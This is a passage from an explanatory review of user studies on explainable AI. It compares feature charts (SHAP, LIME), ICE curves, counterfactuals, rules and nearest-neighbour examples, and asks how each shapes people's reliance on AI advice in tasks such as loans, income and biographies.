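|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | +3 |
| 1 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −5 |

Applicants with no accounts and applicants with four have identical negative bars, but one more account would raise the first group's score by 3 points and lower the second's by 5. The effect also depends on how many accounts an applicant opens. Someone with none gains 3 points by opening one but nothing by opening four. Comparing an applicant's number of accounts with the average of two happens to show correctly whether more or fewer accounts would raise the score in both cases, but this would fail if the score first fell and then rose as accounts increased.

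Advice depends on a comparison with a new value, not with the baseline. An ICE curve would show that comparison directly by plotting the points column.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the difficulty is general. Their theorems cover methods, including SHAP, whose scores account for the whole prediction and are linear, meaning that the scores for two models added together are the sums of their separate scores. For moderately rich classes of model, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including what a person should change to get a different result. The scores are still quite informative for some models, such as the lender's linear rule. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that, for a specific question, running the model again with different inputs can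 work better than a complex scoring method.

### Whether guidance corrects the errors

Showing people more explanations did not reliably help. Alex's three explanations, shown side by side, contained the answers to all four questions, but participants tended to keep using a favourite display and treat the others as confirmation. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation often did not correct the original mistake. After reading about the SHAP chart, one participant still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

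Xuan and colleagues therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that compares each question with a description of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. The 316 participants in their test saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group had the explanation with a short note, another used a chatbot that only pointed out the limits, and a third used the full version. Everyone then took a ten-question quiz about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

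| Group | SHAP: answerable questions right | SHAP: unanswerable questions recognised | ICE: unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits only | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Guidance corrected many of the errors, but people who had used the full chatbot still missed about a third of the unanswerable questions on SHAP charts and two-fifths of those on ICE curves. Their scores on the answerable questions also rose, so they had not just learned to say "cannot tell" to everything.

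It is less clear how much of the gain came from the conversation. The chatbot groups' instructions encouraged them to explore each explanation's limits and suggested questions that closely resembled some in the quiz. These groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group with only a note. A printed list of the same points might have worked nearly as well. The quiz followed immediately, so it does not show whether the gain lasts. The experiment also left out counterfactuals, from which the interviewees had drawn many unsupported conclusions.

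### Weights and rules for a whole model

Users can infer what raising a feature would do from a display of a model's general weights or from a decision tree, provided that it matches the model. *Rules or Weights?* compared how well people use the two. Its 340 online participants saw wines or mushrooms described by six attributes and predicted which of two types a neural network would assign to each. A further 300 people failed the comprehension screening, so the results describe only people who could already read the displays.

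The weights group saw a number to multiply each attribute by, and the sign of the total gave the prediction. The rules group saw a decision tree, and a third group saw a mixture. The weights and the tree were simplified versions of the network that agreed with it on 90% of the cases shown. Each participant made 40 forward predictions and then tried 40 times to reverse a prediction by changing one attribute, for more than 27,000 trials in all. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to rely on memory in others.

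Neither format was better in every case. With the explanation visible, people who had the tree predicted 78.7% of the mushroom answers correctly, compared with 65.6% for those who had the weights. The mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree. For wine, people working from memory did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). Removing the tree lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on mushrooms and 11 on wine, while removing the weights made no clear difference.

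Interviews with 24 students suggest why rules were harder to recall than to read. Following a tree from memory means recalling an attribute, its cut-off and the correct branch, and then doing the same at the next step. A single slip can lead to the wrong answer, as when one student compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72. Students who had seen weights could forget the numbers and still remember that high alcohol pointed towards one type, then adjust that impression as they received feedback. The researchers identified seven strategies in total:

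| Task | Explanation | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiply and add the larger contributions approximately |
| Forward | Weights | Judge from a rough sense of which attributes are high and which way they push |
| Forward | Rules | Follow the tree from cut-off to cut-off |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculate how far one attribute must move to bring the total past zero |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Move an influential attribute until the prediction feels likely to change |
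| Counterfactual | Rules | Push an attribute across a cut-off, usually at the top or bottom of the tree |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model), a program that simulates a person using an explanation. Its simulated memories are easier to retrieve if they are recent or in frequent use. It learns to choose strategies with a high value of

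V = U − γT

where U is the probability of success, T the expected time and γ the cost that the person places on time. The researchers fitted the program to each participant's answers, and its average accuracies then correlated with the human ones at 0.91 for forward predictions and 0.72 for counterfactual changes. Since these were the same participants, the match shows that the seven strategies could have produced the results, not that people actually used them in those proportions.

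In the simulations, the best strategy also depended on the data. Rough judgement reached 73% on the wine data and approximate arithmetic 48%, but on the mushroom data arithmetic reached 63% and rough judgement 53%. The researchers attribute this to the smaller numbers in the mushroom display, which are easier to work with mentally.

Counterfactual questions were harder. On wine, participants reversed the network's prediction in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, while on mushrooms there was no clear difference between formats. Comparing these figures with the forward results exaggerates the difficulty, because guessing gets half of the forward questions right and counterfactual questions have no such 50% baseline. But counterfactual reasoning is also more demanding, because people have to work backwards from the result they want to decide which attribute to change and by how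 much. Many may have avoided this effort, as about 43% of the counterfactual trials with rules in the simulations repeated an earlier change, which was the least accurate strategy.

Some failures came from the explanation rather than the user. When simulated users moved an attribute across a cut-off shown in the wine tree, they reversed the tree's prediction 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. A simplified tree can agree with the network on nine cases in ten and still misplace the boundary between the two types. People who change an attribute only as much as the tree requires end up close to that boundary, where the error matters most.

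### Conclusions about the model and about the world

None of these three user studies tested nearest neighbours, but what a neighbour can establish follows from what the display contains.

| Format | What it supports about the model | What it supports about the world |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bars | How far each current value moved this prediction from the baseline | Nothing about what causes the outcome |
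| General weights or a tree | Roughly how predictions change with the features, if the simplification is accurate | Nothing about what causes the outcome |
| Counterfactual | These changes, made together with all else fixed, would reverse the prediction | Nothing about what would happen after the changes |
| Nearest neighbour with its outcome | The prediction for one similar case, if the display includes it | What happened in that one case |

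A model may rely on income because higher pay helps people repay, or because income and repayment both depend on something the lender never recorded, such as good health. The bar for income could be the same in either case. Counterfactuals are particularly risky here because they are worded like causal claims. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) raises the possibility that they change what people believe about the world as well as about the model.

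## How do people combine their own intuition with each kind of explanation?

People who receive an AI's advice usually have their own beliefs about the subject. A loan officer may think that nurses rarely default, that one missed payment means little, or that the model does badly with self-employed applicants. Chen and colleagues call all such beliefs and rules of thumb "intuition", whether they come from training, experience or the memory of a similar case. Their 2023 study examined how people weigh their intuition against an AI's prediction, and whether feature scores and neighbours affect this differently.

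The study builds on an earlier distinction between how a model decides and how the decision ought to be made. Feature scores describe only how the model decides, so users need some knowledge of the decision itself to spot an error. For example, the rejected applicant's chart shows that the model took 1.5 points off her score for a missed payment. An officer can object that this is too harsh only if the officer already has a view about how much missed payments should count.

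### The tasks and the displays

Half of the 26 participants predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, using nine attributes such as age, occupation, education and weekly work hours. The other half read short online biographies and decided whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. In both tasks the AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

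The feature-based explanations were LIME scores. On the income task, features with bars to the right counted towards a higher income, and those with bars to the left towards a lower one. In the biographies, red highlights marked words that supported the AI's prediction, and blue highlights those that supported another profession.

The example-based explanations showed the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. In the example from the instructions, the person to judge was a 25-year-old pharmacy technician with a high-school diploma. Her neighbours were a 23-year-old pharmacy technician and a 25-year-old surgical technologist. The AI predicted an income below $50,000 for all three women and was right about both neighbours. Copying the nearest neighbour's correct answer would have been right only 63% of the time on the income task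 and 60% on the biography task, so the neighbours did not reveal the answer.

Participants practised on five cases with feedback, then judged 16 cases alone without feedback. They then judged the same 16 in a new order, thinking aloud as they worked, with the AI's predictions shown. The predictions came with feature-based explanations for eight cases and neighbouring examples for the other eight. In each set of eight, the AI was right about five cases and wrong about three.

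Repeating the cases let the researchers see when someone had abandoned a right answer or corrected a wrong one. It also meant that everyone had already seen each case once before giving their "with AI" answer, although people in a pilot often didn't notice the repetition. Since nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, the researchers can compare the two formats but cannot separate the effect of either explanation from the effect of the prediction itself.

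### Three kinds of intuition

From the recordings, Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition, each of which gave people a way to override the AI.

Intuition about the outcome is a person's sense of what the answer should be, which sometimes forms before they look at the AI's output. One participant saw that the person whose income was being predicted drove a truck, recalled that drivers who haul private goods earn well because the job is tough, and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." Another saw a 55-hour working week and immediately chose the higher income. People with a strong intuition that matched the AI's answer decided more quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation. Those with a weak intuition studied the explanation for signs of an error and usually accepted the prediction if they found none. One of them examined a bar chart for a long time,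 found nothing unbelievable in it, and followed the AI because the occupation was unfamiliar.

People used their intuition about which features count as evidence to judge the explanation itself. One participant, who saw the AI predict "professor" for an adjunct clinical lecturer, noticed that the model had used the word "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that the prediction was wrong. People also reasoned with features that the model did not have. They combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage", or judged a biography by its writing style. Several participants read "engineer" in a census profile, imagined a particular kind of engineer, and then judged the explanation's bars as if the profile had specified that kind.

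The same kind of reasoning could also lead people to drop an objection. One participant saw medical words highlighted in support of "professor", decided the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction.

People shown neighbours used their intuition about features to decide whether the cases were really alike. One participant considered a neighbour similar because the two people worked similar hours and had similar schooling. Another rejected a neighbour because an associate's degree and a bachelor's degree can lead to different incomes at that age. People had a reason to override the AI if a neighbour seemed similar and its correct answer contradicted the AI's prediction for the new case.

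Intuition about the AI's limitations is a sense of when such systems fail. One participant stopped trusting a prediction after seeing that the AI's answers for the neighbours were "completely off from the actual income". With feature-based explanations, a few people became suspicious when the scores pointed equally in both directions or were all about the same size, which suggested that the prediction was borderline. Others, mainly those with machine learning experience, drew on general knowledge. They discounted predictions that relied heavily on gender, doubted that the model could account for how one feature changes the meaning of another, or expected it to fail on biographies with an unusual format.

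These categories come from what people said, and Chen and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from the recordings how much each kind of intuition contributed to a decision. The accuracy figures show that overriding the AI is not always right.

### Accuracy with each format

| | No AI | Feature-based | Example-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Income, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
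| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Biographies, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

When the AI was right, people were more accurate with either kind of explanation than on their own. When it was wrong, feature-based explanations roughly halved their accuracy, while neighbouring examples left it about the same. Overall, people shown neighbouring examples gave 74 right answers out of 104 on each task.

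Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and ask readers to focus on the trends rather than the significance tests. The improvement with neighbours over no AI was borderline on income (p = 0.07) and just under the usual threshold on biographies (p = 0.04). The main tests compared each format with no AI, not the two formats with each other.

The table below shows where results differed between the explanation formats. It gives the share of final answers that were right, split by whether the AI was right and whether the participant had been right when working alone.

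| AI's answer | Participant's first answer | Income, features | Income, examples | Biographies, features | Biographies, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 6 of 14 (43%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Right | Right | 44 of 48 (92%) | 47 of 47 (100%) | 45 of 47 (96%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
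| Right | Wrong | 12 of 17 (71%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

Feature-based explanations did better only when the AI was right and the participant had first been wrong. Those who switched to the AI's answer did so either because they saw nothing wrong in the bars or highlights or because they had little confidence in their own answer. Across both tasks, participants switched in 25 of 35 cases with features and in 26 of 42 with neighbours. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits the rest of the table. People deferred to the AI more readily with features, which helped when only the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong.

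When the participant and the AI both started out right, six participants' answers went wrong with feature-based explanations and none did with neighbours. Most of the six disputed a detail, such as the exact weight of one feature, and concluded that the prediction was wrong too. One complained that the weight for occupation was "not high enough". Another noticed that some features counted for the prediction and others against it, and mistook a correct but close prediction for an unreliable one.

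### How feature displays disrupted first judgments

Chen and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations interfere with people's own judgment. In 31 cases, participants with these explanations first answered correctly but the AI was wrong, and in 18 of those cases they switched to a wrong answer. The recordings suggest why they switched. In five of the eight income cases, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation after looking at only some of its bars. In the ten biography cases, participants had a weak view in three and agreed with the highlighted words in another three. In the remaining four, they disagreed with the highlights, for instance because the words seemed meaningless, but still followed the AI.

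Layout was part of the problem, because the highlights covered the text that people were supposed to read. One participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading more, and another said the highlights made them "think less". Neighbours appeared beside or below the case, so people could form a view first and then consult them or ignore them.

Bar charts of feature contributions also require people to judge how much each feature matters, which they seldom do. Someone may be sure that occupation matters more than place of birth without having any opinion on how much more. Seeing exact contributions can lead them to check each one, including those of features they had not thought about, and to doubt a sound first impression. One participant agreed with the AI's prediction, and agreed that age was important, but was still surprised by how much weight age had.

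The table supports this account better for biographies than for income. On biographies, people abandoned a correct first answer in 10 of 17 cases with highlights, but in 5 of 20 with neighbours. On income, the rates were similar, at 8 of 14 cases with bars and 9 of 18 with neighbours. The harm may therefore come more from printing feature scores over the text than from the scores themselves.

Some of the abandoned answers may also have been lucky guesses. A person who is only guessing someone's income will be right half the time at first, and may well guess differently on a second look. The study had no second round without the AI, so it did not measure how often people change their answers for no particular reason.

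### How people learned from neighbours

On the income task, the formats differed most when the AI was wrong and the participant had initially been wrong too. The question had only two answers, so both had made the same mistake. Participants corrected it in 1 of 25 cases with bars and 6 of 21 with neighbours. Everyone who did so with neighbours, on either task, had carefully checked that the case resembled a neighbour whose correct answer differed from the AI's.

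A neighbour can help a reader learn what a feature implies because it pairs features with a real outcome. One participant first thought a biography described a psychologist, but switched to "teacher" after a neighbour that mentioned the same organisation led them to infer that the organisation was involved in teaching. Another overrode the AI's wrong answer of "teacher" after noticing that the biography and both neighbours, who were professors, mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. Neither participant had previously associated these clues with the professions. Highlighting the same words would have shown that the model used them, but would not have explained what they implied to a reader who didn't already know.

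Participants picked up such clues more often from biographies than from census income profiles. Chen and colleagues suspect that text contains more details a reader might not have considered. Every census profile lists the same nine attributes, so a similar example can show how a familiar attribute relates to one person's income but can hardly introduce a new attribute.

Showing neighbours with their correct answers also helped in a way that requires no knowledge of the subject. Anyone can see that the AI was wrong about a similar case and take that as a warning, and the AI was never wrong about both neighbours when it was right about the case itself. Chen and colleagues therefore expect this format to be especially useful to people who know little about the task. As evidence, they cite the five participants who scored lowest when working alone, whose average rose from 43.8% to 52.5% with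 neighbours.

That evidence is weak because the researchers chose these five for their low scores in a single round, and people who do badly in one round tend to do better in the next whatever help they get. Even with neighbours, they scored ten points lower than they would have by copying the AI on every case.

The researchers also expected people whose judgment closely matched the AI's to gain less, because they would seldom have a reason to object when it erred. With feature-based explanations, participants who had agreed with the AI more often when working alone did tend to score lower (correlations of −0.34 on income and −0.41 on biographies). With neighbours, there was little or no such relationship, perhaps because a visible error can raise doubts even in someone who agrees with the AI. But with 13 people per task, correlations of this size could be due to chance.

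Learning from neighbours took effort. Eleven participants preferred the feature-based explanations, ten preferred the neighbours and five had no preference. Those who preferred features often said these were quicker to understand or showed how the AI had reached its answer. Yet seven of the eleven had made better decisions with neighbours, so preference predicted decision quality as poorly here as in the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues.

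### Did people and AI together beat the AI alone?

Chen and colleagues report that neighbours led to complementary performance, because participants who saw them scored 71%, higher than both participants' score alone and the AI's 62.5%. The AI had that score because the researchers chose ten cases it got right and six it got wrong for each participant. On data held back from training, the same models were right 80.8% of the time on income and 75.4% on biographies.

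The study included so many errors because measuring overreliance requires enough wrong predictions, and a deliberately bad model would have produced unrealistic mistakes and explanations. But this also lowered the AI's performance to the level of the participants, who scored 61.1% and 60.0% alone, which matters for complementary performance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 74 studies in which human-AI pairs did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Pairs did better than that when the humans outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI outperformed the humans.

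The published counts make it possible to estimate how the participants would have done with the AI at its usual accuracy. The estimate is this reference's own calculation and does not appear in the study. It assumes that people would respond to each right or wrong prediction just as they did in the experiment, and changes only how common each kind is:

team accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

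where p is the AI's accuracy. Each participant saw five right predictions and three wrong ones in each format, so the 13 participants on a task made 65 decisions with right advice and 39 with wrong advice. With neighbours on the income task, they answered correctly in 59 of the 65 and 15 of the 39:

0.808 × 59/65 + 0.192 × 15/39 = 0.733 + 0.074 = 0.807

The corresponding counts for the other combinations are 56 and 7 with features on income, 58 and 9 with features on biographies, and 55 and 19 with neighbours on biographies.

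| | On the cases shown | At the AI's usual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income, AI alone | 62.5% | 80.8% |
| Income, person alone | 61.1% | 66.9% |
| Income, features | 60.6% | 73.1% |
| Income, examples | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Biographies, AI alone | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| Biographies, person alone | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Biographies, features | 64.4% | 73.0% |
| Biographies, examples | 71.2% | 75.8% |

People shown neighbours still do better than people shown features, but the difference shrinks from about 11 points to 8 on income and from 7 to 3 on biographies. Their gain over the AI alone almost disappears. In 1,000 income cases, the AI would make 192 errors. People shown neighbours would correct about 74 of these, but they would also reject about 75 of the AI's 808 right answers. On biographies, they would correct about 120 errors and reject about 116 right answers. In the experiment, AI errors were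 so common that the same behaviour produced a clear gain.

The estimate also makes feature-based explanations look more helpful. On the cases shown, they seemed not to help on income and to help only a little on biographies. At the AI's usual accuracy, people using them would score 6 points higher than they would alone on income and 10 points higher on biographies, because more of the AI's advice would be right. They would still score higher if they copied the AI every time.

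These figures are rough because they rest on 39 wrong predictions per format and task. Chance alone could move the estimates for neighbours by six to eight points in either direction, so they are too imprecise to show whether the pair would score slightly above or slightly below the AI. The original result has a similar weakness. On biographies, the 64.4% with highlights was also higher than the AI's score and the participants' own. That would make highlights complementary too, but the finding rests on two decisions out of 104.

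People might also behave differently with a better AI. They would see it make fewer errors on the neighbouring examples, so they might accept its advice more readily and make fewer corrections, both good and bad. Participants in the experiment got no feedback while using the AI, so they had little chance to adjust. The calculation still shows that the evidence for complementary performance depends on a selection of cases that the AI got wrong unusually often.

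### An unusual group of participants

Chen and colleagues recruited participants through Twitter and the internal message boards of a large technology company, and chose 26 of the 237 people who signed up to vary their backgrounds. Even so, 73% had graduate degrees, 42% called themselves experts in machine learning, and another 31% had used it often. Only one person had no experience with it. Many were software engineers or doctoral students. The participants were not experts in salaries or professions, so the study provides little evidence about how a loan officer or a doctor would use explanations in their own field.

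The researchers found no effect of participants' backgrounds, but a sample this small would reveal only very large ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) provides evidence that experience with AI matters. It measured how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's. With written explanations, people without AI experience switched to wrong advice 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced people. Bar charts misled the experienced group most. With them, this group switched to wrong advice 59.0% of the time and to right advice only 53.0%. If that holds more widely, a sample full of machine-learning specialists may make bar charts look worse, relative to other formats, than a sample of the general public would.

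Thinking aloud probably made people more attentive than they would be at work, as it may have done in the laboratory study by Buçinca and colleagues. They read and discussed the explanations, but with bars and highlights they still accepted most of the AI's errors. This counts against one common explanation of overreliance, that people follow wrong advice because they don't read the explanation. Neighbours may lose their advantage among people who only glance at them, since comparing cases takes work. Some later experiments with larger samples have not found that advantage.

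### Language models as stand-in participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated the study with 14 language models in place of people to test whether such models could help researchers choose between explanation methods before paying for a user study. They prompted each model to pretend to be a participant with some technical knowledge of machine learning and gave it five solved cases. The model then judged 416 cases per task under three conditions: without AI advice, with advice and LIME scores, and with advice and two neighbours.

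The original materials were no longer available, so Kenny and colleagues built new cases, again aiming for an AI that was right 62.5% of the time. For income, they used a census dataset published in 1996, when $50,000 was worth considerably more than in 2018, the year of the original study's data. The models received LIME scores as numbers in the prompt, so there were no coloured highlights to draw attention away from the text.

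The researchers expected the models to rank the three conditions in the same order as people did, but not to match people's accuracy. On income, the human order was neighbours first, then no AI, then features. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. With three conditions and no ties, the only other possible values are 0.5 and −0.5, and swapping two adjacent conditions lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

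All 14 models had positive scores. Four reproduced the human order exactly, nine scored 0.5, and one scored 0.87 because of a tie. But for six models, the 95% interval included negative values, and two of those intervals ran from −1 to 1, which is compatible with any order.

Participants scored 61.1% without the AI and 60.6% with features, a difference of about half a decision in 104, so the last two places in the human order could easily have been the other way round. A model that ranked features above no AI would lose 0.5 in correlation for contradicting what was probably noise. A model that ranked neighbours below no AI would lose the same amount for contradicting the study's main finding. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether a model did best with neighbours.

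On biographies, the models were already so accurate without advice that explanations had little room to improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues treat this as a ceiling effect and base their main analysis on income alone. The biographies are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The researchers argue that memorised answers would raise accuracy equally in all conditions, but add that this argument holds only if accuracy still has room to improve.

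The exercise gives modest support to the claim that neighbours with known outcomes contain useful information, since a model that cannot be visually distracted or lose patience can also benefit from them. It is not a replication with people. Repeated answers from one model do not vary as different people's answers do, and because the model reads every number in its prompt, the exercise cannot test whether highlights make people read less. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to user studies, not a replacement.

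## Do similar examples beat feature charts in other text and table tasks?

Neighbouring examples improved accuracy in the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, but only 26 people took part. Experiments with hundreds of participants have found no general advantage for examples. In one of the largest, a feature-based format did best, and in two others no format clearly led to better decisions than the rest. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things and built their examples in different ways.

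### A task where feature charts did best

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, say an explanation should help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. Trusting it to the right degree should lead people to rely on it appropriately. Suppose the lender's model has a cut-off of 8 and rejects one applicant with a score of 1 and another with a score of 7. A loan officer who recognises when the model is uncertain should be readier to question the second rejection, because that score is much closer to the cut-off.

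The study had two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. For each of 32 cases, participants answered alone, then saw the model's prediction and gave a final answer. The model's predictions were confident in some cases and doubtful in others. A closing survey tested participants' understanding of the model and asked how well they thought they understood it.

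One group saw predictions without explanations, and the others each saw one of four formats: feature importance, feature contribution, nearest neighbours or counterfactuals. Feature importance usually describes the model as a whole, while feature contributions explain a single prediction, as the lender's bar chart does.

On reoffending, feature contributions met more of the three aims than the other formats, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. On forest cover, many of the formats met none of the aims. Wang and Yin extended the work a year later in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), which reports three experiments with a simpler and a more complex kind of model. Feature contributions still did better than the other formats on the familiar task with the complex model, even though a bar chart only approximates such a model and can describe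 a simple one almost completely.

This result conflicts less with Chen and colleagues' findings than it appears to. Understanding the model is one of the three aims, and a neighbour's real outcome could help someone make a better decision without improving their score on a test of how the model works. Calibrated trust is closer to what Chen and colleagues measured, and the two studies seem to disagree on it.

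### Does knowledge of the subject explain it?

In a pilot study by Wang and Yin, 83% of participants felt they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover, which may explain why the charts worked better on the reoffending task. Most people have some opinion about whether earlier arrests should raise a defendant's predicted risk, but few could say whether a certain altitude should count towards a prediction of spruce.

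This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not isolate it. The two tasks they compared also differ in their features, in the difficulty of the cases and probably in how much people care about the answer, and any of these could have produced the difference. A direct test would teach half of the participants about forests and keep everything else the same. Participants also reported their own knowledge, and someone can be sure about what makes people reoffend and be wrong. A chart that matches such a false belief might be easy to understand and still lead to a bad decision.

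*Are Explanations Helpful?* draws a mostly negative conclusion about explanations in the unfamiliar forest cover task, and does not single out neighbours with known outcomes as an exception. Chen and colleagues expected such neighbours to be especially useful to people who know little about a task, so forest cover seems like a task where they would help.

### Loans and common-sense questions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, came closer to repeating the income task on a larger scale. At the University of Cagliari, they asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications described by eleven features. Most participants knew little about such decisions. One group worked without AI, and a second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its usual accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw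 all of this plus one kind of explanation:

- the three nearest neighbours, with the AI's prediction for each
- a SHAP bar chart
- an if-then rule that was enough to produce the prediction with high probability
- three counterfactual versions of the applicant

Everyone practised on eight loans with feedback and then judged eight more without it. The AI was correct on five of those last eight, the same proportion as in Chen and colleagues' study. Participants saw its advice before giving any answer of their own.

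Cau and Spano predicted that the bar charts would lead to the highest accuracy but found no clear support for this. Pairwise comparisons showed no differences in accuracy between any of the groups. Neighbours had no measurable effect on accuracy, agreement with the AI or how difficult people found the task.

The paper's evidence that counterfactuals improved accuracy is weaker than its abstract suggests. The result was p = 0.0149, which missed the threshold of p < 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The remaining evidence comes from follow-up analyses. On the usual interpretation, the benefit was 0.87 in log-odds when the AI was wrong and 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. That would mean counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice without affecting their response to good advice. Cau and Spano instead interpret the figures as a sign that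 counterfactuals can confuse people when the AI is right.

The loans themselves may have hidden differences between the formats. Averaging the published results for each loan shows how often people followed the advice:

| AI's advice | AI's confidence | Loans | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

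Participants followed the AI's correct advice 69% of the time and its wrong advice 77% of the time. Their final accuracy was about 52%, little better than chance and worse than the AI's 62.5%. They evidently found the AI's mistakes reasonable and doubted some of its correct answers. Everyone judged the same eight loans, so the result might have been different with other loans.

The AI's confidence affected how often people agreed with it far more than the explanation format did. High confidence multiplied the odds of agreement by about 3.4. Every group with advice saw the confidence figure, so many people may have used it as a shortcut and given the similar examples or feature charts little weight. However, when asked what had influenced them, they ranked explanations above the AI information.

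The study also tested whether explanations work better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". Cau and Spano measured it with six questions, divided participants at the median, and found almost no difference in accuracy between the halves (p = 0.78). This is weak evidence against the idea that neighbours fail in online experiments because participants dislike the work of comparing cases. However, the study did not measure how much effort participants put into each loan, which can differ from their general liking for hard thinking.

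*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) tested an even wider range of formats on text. Its 286 participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions that required common sense, such as which season would best suit a hiker who dislikes insects and has a pollen allergy. A virtual robot suggested an answer to each of 14 questions and was wrong on five. One of eight groups saw no explanations. Each of the others saw a different type, such as three similar stories with their answers, relevance scores for features, a counterfactual or a decision tree.

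Accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups. Neither did trust in the robot, the time people took, or how often they accepted right and wrong suggestions. What did differ was how people rated the explanations on a 30-question survey with a maximum score of 210:

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Similar cases | 172 |
| Sentence naming the main feature | 170 |
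| Feature scores | 167 |
| Share of experts who chose the answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| No explanation | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

Only the counterfactual scored clearly higher than no explanation, and the table of probabilities scored clearly lower than every other explanation. People who gave higher ratings were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15, so ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

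Neither study shows that examples and feature charts work equally well. Silva and colleagues had about 36 people per format. Cau and Spano had about 48, each of whom saw three wrong recommendations, for a total of 144 such decisions per format. Accuracy on those loans was around 23%, so chance alone could move the difference between two formats by about ten points in either direction, and by more if some people are consistently better than others. A ten-point advantage could have gone unnoticed. A difference as large as the 20 points Chen and colleagues found on income when the AI was wrong would probably have shown up.

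### Examples that make wrong advice more convincing

Silva and colleagues wrote all the explanations by hand, and when the robot suggested a wrong answer, they wrote an explanation that supported it. Their similar cases could therefore only support the AI's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants sometimes saw neighbours whose known answers contradicted the AI.

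After each story, participants also answered an exploratory question about how much they agreed with the robot. On average, people who saw similar cases leaned towards agreeing with its wrong suggestions, while those who saw feature scores leaned towards disagreeing. Silva and colleagues report a clear difference only between the decision tree and two feature-based formats, and warn against relying on single questions. Participants' actual answers did not follow this pattern, and some apparently accepted suggestions they disagreed with.

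Two other experiments, reported in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), compared rule-based and example-based explanations of advice on managing diabetes. Both types of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than advice without an explanation. The rules gave people a slightly better understanding of the system. The study didn't include a feature chart, so it provides evidence on whether examples help at all, but not on whether they help more than feature charts.

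The second is an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and other colleagues, which Cau and Spano summarise. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with examples than with feature-based or rule-based explanations. One possible reason is that a model tends to be confident when similar cases in its training data all have the same outcome, so the examples shown with a confident mistake would mostly support it. If this conjecture is right, examples are least likely to reveal the errors that the model makes with most confidence.

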